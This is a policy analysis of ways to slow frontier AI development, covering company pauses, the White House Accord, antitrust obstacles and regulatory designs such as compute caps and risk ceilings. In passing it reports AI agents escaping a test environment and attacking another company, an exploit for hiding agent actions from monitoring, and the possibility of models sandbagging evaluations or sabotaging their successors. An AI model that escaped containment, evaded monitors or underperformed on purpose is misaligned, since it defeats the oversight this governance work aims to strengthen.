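In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Restraint on those terms disappears when a rival is close behind, which is when models of the race predict the strongest pressure to cut corners.

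The pauses that summer had a different cause. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company said meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

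In September, a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

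These pauses are good evidence that a developer will make real sacrifices when its own systems misbehave. They are much weaker evidence that it would let a rival get ahead. Each company was repairing its own security, did not ask competitors to wait, and resumed once it was satisfied with the repairs. Outsiders also had to take some of this on trust. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

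### From a call for pacing to a six-week delay

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down deliberately. He had seen little point in such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents, but now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei had proposed, which is some evidence for the race to the top. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. His argument is fair for faults that customers notice, but weaker for harm to third parties.

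According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation was under way, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require pacing with little time to set it up, though preparation would make the policy more effective and less costly. If so, there is less reason to rely on voluntary promises in the meantime.

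On 30 November, Anthropic acted alone and postponed pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to security, monitoring and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

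This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer giving up time without an accident prompting it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is short compared with the delays in Gan's model, where even a full year under a common rule leaves much of the danger in place. In that model, arriving six weeks late would lower one developer's chance of winning the prize only slightly, from 33% to about 31%.

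Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping, for 14 days, with research on later models, except for safety work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show how Google responded to it. A better test will be whether any rival postpones its own training in the following months.

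OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. UA.News does not report that they announced a matching delay in that reply. Amodei concluded that voluntary steps were not enough and that only a law could secure widespread compliance.

### The White House Accord

The most formal voluntary commitment came on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

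- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks these controls and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord also establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass audits of very different strictness.

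The signatories have since set deadlines. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House said they would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but none concerns the pace of development.

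Audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, racing developers respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, up from 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on research lowers it to 4%. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it yields 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the original speed, but it is 66% after they speed up. In the model, developers offset part of the safety gain by going faster because the accord doesn't change their reward for arriving first.

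That is a useful warning about policies that address only safety work, but it doesn't predict what the accord will do. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so the result leaves out the chance that a good auditor will find a fault that would otherwise have caused a disaster.

### Competition law stands in the way of an agreement

If one company's restraint achieves little, rivals could slow down together, but in the United States this may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade, and a pact to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections cover such pacts only in part. Under one of these protections, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standards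 work by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits of the cooperation against the harm to competition.

Lawyers disagree about how a pacing agreement would fare under antitrust law. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. Bergmayer suggests that the companies could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and helps competition.

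Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European precedent. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion. The case shows how a shared minimum standard can become a limit that no company exceeds, but it does not show that joint safety standards are unlawful.

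Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety issues. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed that safety work does not require an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern.

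Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different activities in mind. Telling a rival about a security flaw is far safer legally than agreeing with that rival on the date of the next training run. The government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information protects technical warnings, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals would need to exchange information on these subjects for pacing to last. Companies could reduce the problem by reporting unreleased progress to an outside body instead of to each other, though an agreement about speed would still need legal protection.

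No such protection had arrived by early October, when companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A much narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Its text has gone into an annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A limit set by statute would avoid most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

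### Would pacing protect the companies already ahead?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want barriers to entry. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes a similar objection from Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, to commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Their concern has a practical basis, because if the largest developers design the tests that a model must pass before release, they can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

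Critics also point to financial motives. An analyst suggests in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that a call for caution may have helped Anthropic with investors before its stock-market listing. Later events fit this only partly. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay to its next model 11 days later, after it had raised the money. Altman said in September that he would postpone OpenAI's listing because of safety concerns. Companies may have mixed motives, but a policy that suits them may still be sound.

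The models make the objection harder to dismiss. In Gan's model, adding developers makes the race more dangerous, so it is easy to argue for keeping newcomers out on safety grounds. Under a common rule, the developer that is ahead when the rule takes effect also stays ahead.

Pacing could instead erode the incumbents' lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits while the follower goes at full speed until the two are level. A rule modelled on this would restrain only companies at the frontier and let others catch up. It would also put more companies close together at the front, which is when the pressure to race would be strongest if the limit ever lapsed. A regulator who wants to answer Ferguson's objection could apply the limit only to frontier work, set it without giving the leading companies control of the tests, and let smaller developers grow until they reach the limit.

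## Choose what the rule limits

A common rule has to limit something that a regulator can observe. It could limit the size of a training run, the share of compute that goes to research, the models that help with that research, or the danger itself. What the rule leaves unrestricted matters as much as what it limits, because developers will try to gain speed there.

Some limits, such as a windfall clause, would reduce the reward for arriving first. Most leave the reward unchanged and restrict some ways of earning it, which slows the race only if developers can't easily switch to others. The domestic designs are still proposals, except for duties that apply above a training-compute threshold. Most of the evidence about these designs comes from engineering assessments and models with assumed inputs.

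### Duties above a training threshold

The threshold laws determine which models bring extra duties but don't limit how fast developers can move, so the reward for being first stays the same. The regulator needs only one number, the model's total training compute, but has to trust the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify it.

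Better algorithms make that number a worse guide to capability every year. Suppose that each year a developer needs only a third as much compute to get the same result. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. If the developer needed only a sixth as much each year, it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

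| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency triples yearly | Compute needed if efficiency rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed for a capability therefore falls from the American threshold to below the European one in about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one.

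Meanwhile, Ansari reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, a rate that would make it 64 times larger in three years. A fixed threshold would then cover many unremarkable models while missing small ones with abilities that are now rare. To cover every model with a given ability, a regulator has to lower the threshold over time, but to cover only the most advanced models it has to raise it, as Belfield intends. A single threshold can't do both. A rule about racing concerns the leading developers, so it needs the rising threshold.

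Developers can also obtain capability after training. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and they usually do better with more time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. Every answer then takes extra compute, so the developer still needs a lot of hardware to offer the capability widely.

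Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a separate problem because it is part of training but hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that pretraining was once thought to take roughly 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the later stages take 20% of the total, training takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The model exceeds the American threshold only if the developer counts those later stages.

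A regulator that limits training runs also has to decide what counts as part of a run. *Thomson* (2026) calculates the compute used to train a family of language models by following the EU's guidelines, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and average utilisation. It includes 32 additional chips that ran a model to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. Without such guidance, another developer might have left those chips out. Ball and Ramakrishnan add harder cases, such as a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release.

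A developer near the threshold can use these ambiguities to stay under it. It can also avoid the threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or enlarging a model after training it below the threshold. The EU can designate a model regardless of its compute. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because officials with few resources need a definite cutoff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute should not be used alone.

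### Approval before a large run, or a cap on its size

Under Belfield's proposal, only developers that submit to government oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier models. Few companies can train such models, and each does so only once or twice a year, so there would be few applications. This licence would determine which large training runs may start, but would not restrict smaller runs, experiments or inference.

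The compute threshold should decide only who has to apply for a licence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects using such a rough proxy to define when a risky activity may go ahead. The regulator would have to judge applications on other evidence, such as tests of the previous model and the developer's plans for stopping a run that goes wrong. This is difficult because the new model doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A licence that required fresh approval partway through a run would give the regulator another chance to assess the risks.

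Licensing may not slow the race if officials handle applications in the order they arrive, because companies then gain by applying early, perhaps before their safety plans are ready. Officials could avoid this by deciding all frontier applications on the same dates.

A cap would instead forbid any run above a set size. It stops companies from gaining a lead by spending more on a single run, but they can still gain one by finding better algorithms. Suppose frontier runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Without a cap, runs would become 12 times as effective each year, or 144 times as effective after two years. With a cap fixed at today's size, they would be only nine times as effective after two years, or 36 times if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

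A cap on single runs also doesn't limit total compute, so a developer could use its spare chips for experiments that make the next permitted run more efficient. It could also train several models within the cap and have them work together. To detect these workarounds, the regulator would have to track which models were developed from which others, as well as the size of each run.

### A pause or minimum shares of compute

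The AI Futures Project offers four options and suggests adopting them roughly from easiest to hardest, starting with a temporary pause. The simplest version of the pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would have to confirm that no compute trains or improves a model. Companies could prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data before it starts, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A pause removes the opportunity to get ahead while it lasts, but companies would still benefit from getting ahead once it ends.

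Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that the timing of a pause matters even if safety research achieves nothing. The paper uses the same takeoff scenario as Gan's work on racing, but with a single developer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer later gets through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability, because the developer spends it running a more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause would shrink or disappear if rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous.

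The second option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for capability research. The project assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research.

Most of the rule's effect on racing comes from the customer minimum, because it stops developers from putting all their remaining compute into capability research, as they do in Gan's race model when the rule sets only a safety share. The minimum is also demanding, at 70% in the example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, leaving at most 27% for customers.

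Auditors would have to verify that the compute classed as customer service really served customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back, or could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. The government would also measure capabilities, including those of unreleased models, and raise the minimums if progress was too fast. Companies could make a model underperform on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could detect this, for example by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and checking whether its performance jumps.

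The minimums limit how a company divides its compute but not how much it owns. Because compute keeps growing, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% in Gan's race model delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22. A company could also buy more chips to regain its speed. With a research share of 5% instead of 50%, it would need ten times as much total compute to do the same research, and it would have to use 70% of that total for customers. It might meet that requirement by giving inference away, which would be expensive but perhaps worth it to a company with rich investors and a chance at a large prize.

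A gentler rule would take the extra compute for safety research from customers and leave capability research alone. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which limits how much service customers can lose, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But under the gentler rule every capability arrives on the same date as before, and the model includes no rival developers. The result supports funding safety work from customers' compute if the only aim is a safer developer, but it doesn't show that a regulator can leave capability research unlimited when several developers are racing.

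### Why the safety work would be published

A rule that required companies to use a quarter of their compute for safety research would give them a reason to label capability research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to catch this because the companies know far more about their own projects and much of the work is both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

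The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check that the company published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but gain no lead, because all its competitors would share the benefit. Publication would also let outsiders spot the worst abuses.

The proposal begins with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any capability progress. Once the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capability progress, the minimum would rise to 25%.

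Publishing safety research can also make it less useful. A company may keep its production code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, and experiments on older or simpler systems may reveal less about the models it sells. The project's fallback is to keep the work private and have auditors confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from it.

Publishing findings reduces the reward for arriving first only for the findings that are published. In Gan's race model, developers slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings at once, but here they would publish only the safety portion.

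### A minimum age for models used in research

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic already imposes a similar wait of 14 days on itself. The project recommends either this rule or the compute minimums.

The rule limits which models can help with research but doesn't limit the amount of compute. It slows progress most when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor, and the public would usually get a new model before the company used it in research.

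This rule takes away part of the reward for arriving first. Normally, a leading developer can immediately use its new model to help develop the next one and extend its lead. A nine-month wait delays that advantage, although the leader's wait still ends before its rivals' does. The rule doesn't affect revenue from customers.

Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring would be useful, but companies could pass off capability work as exempt. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. The regulator would also need to define when training ends. Otherwise, a company could start the nine months early by declaring a model finished, then keep improving it with fine-tuning.

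### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk a company's work would create over a coming period. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and hold each company below a ceiling such as a 1% existential risk per month.

A ceiling limits the risk itself and lets the company choose how to stay under it, if it can. A company could use a safer but less efficient design, or pay for more monitoring. If it caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, it could withdraw the model until it had a remedy. None of these steps would count toward a compute minimum.

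In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan contrasts a risk ceiling with compute minimums, which fix the use of compute. The minimums set the date at which capabilities arrive and let the risk vary, while a ceiling does the reverse. How much the results differ depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan sets both rules so that each causes a 12-month delay at an assumed level of productivity. If the true productivity is half that level, the delay is still 12 months under the minimums but 25 months under the ceiling. At a quarter of that level, the delay under the ceiling is 52 months. Developers under the minimums would keep to the original schedule, but their models would be more dangerous than Gan's assumed productivity implies.

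Gan also tries ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to fit:

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe across the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | From a fall of 15 points to a fall of 71 |
| Pause with freed compute moved to safety research | From a fall of 21 points to a fall of 68 |
| Minimum age for research models | From a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |
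| Risk ceiling | From a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |

The first two rules do well because they move compute into safety research early. The other two delay development at a late stage. That helps if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, but otherwise it adds months with very dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, even the compute minimums raise the probability by about five points, and the age rule raises it by 17. These results come from the same invented scenario as Gan's other papers, and they assume that assessors measure the risk correctly.

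That last assumption favours the ceiling, because real assessors would face constant pressure from companies to judge their models safe. A government could also use a disputed estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a count of chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems and adds that a monthly ceiling may not account for research that pays off only in the long run. The ceiling in its example also applies to each company separately, so three companies at the limit would together create a risk of about 3% a month, and five would create about 5%.

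Under a well-run ceiling, the first company to finish would still win the race, but a company that neglected safety would have to slow down, and one that could show its work was safe could go faster. Skipping precautions would no longer improve a team's score in Armstrong and colleagues' game.

### Taxes and tradable allowances

A tax on compute raises its price but lets each company decide how much to use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists excise taxes on specific AI activities as a possible instrument, but notes that the activity is hard to measure and may move elsewhere, and that it is uncertain who ends up paying. To slow the race, the tax would have to cost developers more than they expect to gain from going faster. It would be least effective on the best-funded companies, which are often in the lead.

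Tradable allowances fix the number of permits, and trading sets their price. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can buy and sell. The number of permits a run needs would depend on an independent evaluation of the developer's safeguards. For example, with invented multipliers of 0.5 for strong safeguards and 2 for weak ones, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Better safeguards would therefore directly reduce a developer's spending on permits. The cap would no longer limit computation exactly, because if every developer earned the lower multiplier, they could together use twice the nominal total.

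Christoph acknowledges difficulties in his opinion piece. Regulators at first issued too many permits in the EU's carbon market and the price crashed, although covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. Developers could also split their work into runs too small to need a permit. Trading raises another problem for a rule aimed at racing, because the company that gains most from being first will bid most for permits and could end up with a larger share of frontier compute than before. Capping each company's permits would prevent that but make the market less flexible.

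Another version of the idea, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), aims to make AI more accessible and sustainable through efficiency, not to address racing. Under *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's longer scenario, companies would buy permits to build computing capacity at auction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats that design as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with payments to citizens, but harder to evade because companies buy the permits before they build. Permits for capacity would also cover experiments and inference, which permits for training runs miss.

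Any price on compute encourages companies to get more out of each operation. That is the goal of a rule meant to save energy, but it weakens a rule meant to slow capability growth, because efficiency gains make a given cap less restrictive each year.

### Limits built into chips

Chips could enforce some of these limits themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes meters that count a chip's operations, limits on how fast chips can exchange data, and off-switches that stop a chip unless it holds a valid licence. In one licensing scheme, a chip would run at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired.

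Most of these mechanisms are years away. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Older chips would remain in use throughout. Ansari rates networking limits inside the chip as speculative.

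Networking limits also face a problem that better engineering won't solve. They would work by keeping unapproved groups of chips from training a large model together, but startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, so they are weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model the same way, but they do suggest that the limits could become less effective by the time the chips were in place.

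A meter can help enforce a cap on training runs, but it can't show whether an experiment is safety research or capability research. Chip-level limits therefore affect the race only through the rule they enforce. They also let whoever controls the licences shut down an industry.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies, for example those that spend, or plan to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A company's duties could then cover everything it does, including work on models below any compute threshold.

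Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a company's monitoring. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of something the bank does, whereas a drug doesn't change once it leaves the factory. American law often regulates banks by size and drugs one at a time.

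They also reject applying the rules only to models with demonstrably dangerous properties. A company could then avoid regulation by not looking for those properties, and the public depends on companies to look.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that company-level thresholds miss small developers with influential models, and gives China's DeepSeek as an example. They may also catch big firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI spending would exclude those firms but still miss the small developers. It would also become less effective as efficiency improves. If compute were the only cost and efficiency tripled each year, work that cost $1 billion would cost about $37 million after three years. Companies could also split their spending between affiliates or book it under another heading.

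The case for covering companies rather than individual models is stronger for a limit on pace than for the transparency duties in today's laws. Minimum shares of compute, a minimum age for research models and a risk ceiling all apply to a company's whole operation, so they don't depend on how anyone counts a particular model's FLOP. A small firm that copies last year's capabilities also doesn't set the pace, so a limit on pace doesn't need to cover it. The state laws already combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold for their heavier duties, and a pacing rule could use a threshold for AI spending in the same way. It could also include a power to add a smaller developer that reached the frontier cheaply.

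Minimum shares of compute look like the best first limit on pace. Auditors can check them against records of chip use, they bind every covered company in the same way, and they lower the risk in all ten of Gan's cases. A risk ceiling would be a better rule if there were assessors that both companies and the public had reason to trust, which is why the AI Futures Project considers it ideal but puts it last.

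| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves free | What someone must observe | How a company could game it | Effect on the reward for arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above a training threshold | Which models bring duties | Pace, experiments, inference | Total training compute | Stay just below; dispute the count; shift work to inference | None |
| Approval of large runs | Which runs may start | Smaller runs and experiments | Plans and safety evidence before training | Split runs; apply before plans are ready | None, unless officials also control timing |
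| Cap on run size | The largest permitted run | Total compute and algorithms | Each run's size and the models it builds on | Combine several smaller models | None; outspending rivals on one run no longer helps |
| Pause | No capability training | Efficiency work by engineers | That no compute improves models | Stockpile training data beforehand | Suspended until the pause ends |
| Minimum shares for customers and published safety work | Capability research's share of compute | Total compute owned | How the company uses its chips; what it publishes | Disguise research as customer service; buy more chips | Smaller for published findings only; companies can't shift more compute into research |
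| Nine-month minimum age for research models | Which models assist research | Amount of compute | Which model does which work | Relabel research; declare training finished early | Smaller, because a new model can't extend the lead at once |
| Risk ceiling | Monthly risk per company | Pace and methods | The risk itself, through outside assessors | Press assessors; hide capabilities | Unchanged, but skipping safety no longer helps |
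| Compute tax | The price of compute | The amount used | Taxable computation | Move or relabel work | Unchanged; speed costs more |
| Tradable allowances | Total permitted compute | Who uses it | Compute used and permits held | Split runs; buy up permits | Unchanged; rivals compete for permits |
| Limits in chips | What a chip can do | The purpose of the work; older chips | Meter readings and licences | Tamper with chips; train over the internet | Depends on the rule the chips enforce |
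| Company-based trigger | Which companies the rule covers | Everything, until the rule adds a limit | Spending on AI | Split spending between affiliates | None by itself |

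## Set how strict the rule is

Once a regulator has chosen what to limit, it has to choose a number, such as a minimum of 25% of compute for safety research or a maximum risk of 1% a month. A 5% minimum changes nothing for a company that already uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and a low ceiling on risk may be impossible to meet if that research achieves less than the regulator hoped. Most evidence on limits that are too loose or too strict comes from formal models with assumed inputs. The evidence also includes one well-documented real case, the car exhaust limits that the US Congress set in 1970, when no carmaker could meet them.

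### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a lax safety standard can do harm. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, then a specialist company adapts it for a field such as healthcare or law and sells the result. Both companies can pay to improve the product's safety and performance. Improving either raises revenue, which the companies share. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety and penalises any company that misses it.

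If the minimum applies only to the specialist, the developer can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference before selling anything.

The paper's simplest example shows how this lowers the total. The companies split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding x units of safety costs x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is therefore 0.5.

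Now suppose the regulator requires 0.4 units of safety. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.4. The developer then earns 0.2 as its share of the revenue from safety and spends nothing. Before the rule, it earned 0.25 and spent 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. The developer therefore gains from the rule, and the product becomes 20% less safe while meeting the legal standard.

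In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below that range, the developer does better by carrying on as before. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 raises safety, although the specialist does all the safety work.

The effect occurs only if the minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would reach without it, and falls wholly or mainly on the specialist. The companies must also be willing to invest in both safety and performance without regulation, which they won't be if improving one makes the other much more expensive. When costs rise with the square of investment, as in the example, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a minimum that backfires under these conditions. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue doesn't reliably prevent this.

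The remedy is to regulate both companies at a suitable level. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's total payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Both companies would have gained by agreeing to these levels without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

The EU and state threshold laws place their main duties on the developer, and in this model a rule that covers only the developer never backfires. A rule could backfire if it exempted developers and covered only the businesses that adapt developers' AI systems. The model includes only one developer, so it can't be used to study how a weak rule affects a race.

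### Requiring safety work without limiting speed

In Gan's race model, rival developers respond to a safety requirement by going faster, which offsets part of its benefit. They speed up because delay reduces the danger by less when they know more about safety. The table compares three safety shares that Gan imposes on every developer. Its middle column, calculated from Gan's formulas, gives the probability of catastrophe if the developers had kept their research share at 50%.

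| Required safety share | Research share developers choose | Catastrophe probability if research stayed at 50% | Catastrophe probability after developers respond | Catastrophe probability if a common rule also limits research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra speed cancels only about a quarter of the benefit in both lower rows, so a minimum safety share is still worth having if a regulator can't get anything more. But five times as much safety work achieves far less than a limit on research does with no extra safety work.

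In the bottom row, developers can stop serving customers because the model leaves out the revenue they would lose. Real companies need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably speed up less.

A government could also try to make safety cheaper instead of compulsory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects the way developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which makes them more competitive. In this model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat better can often make things worse.

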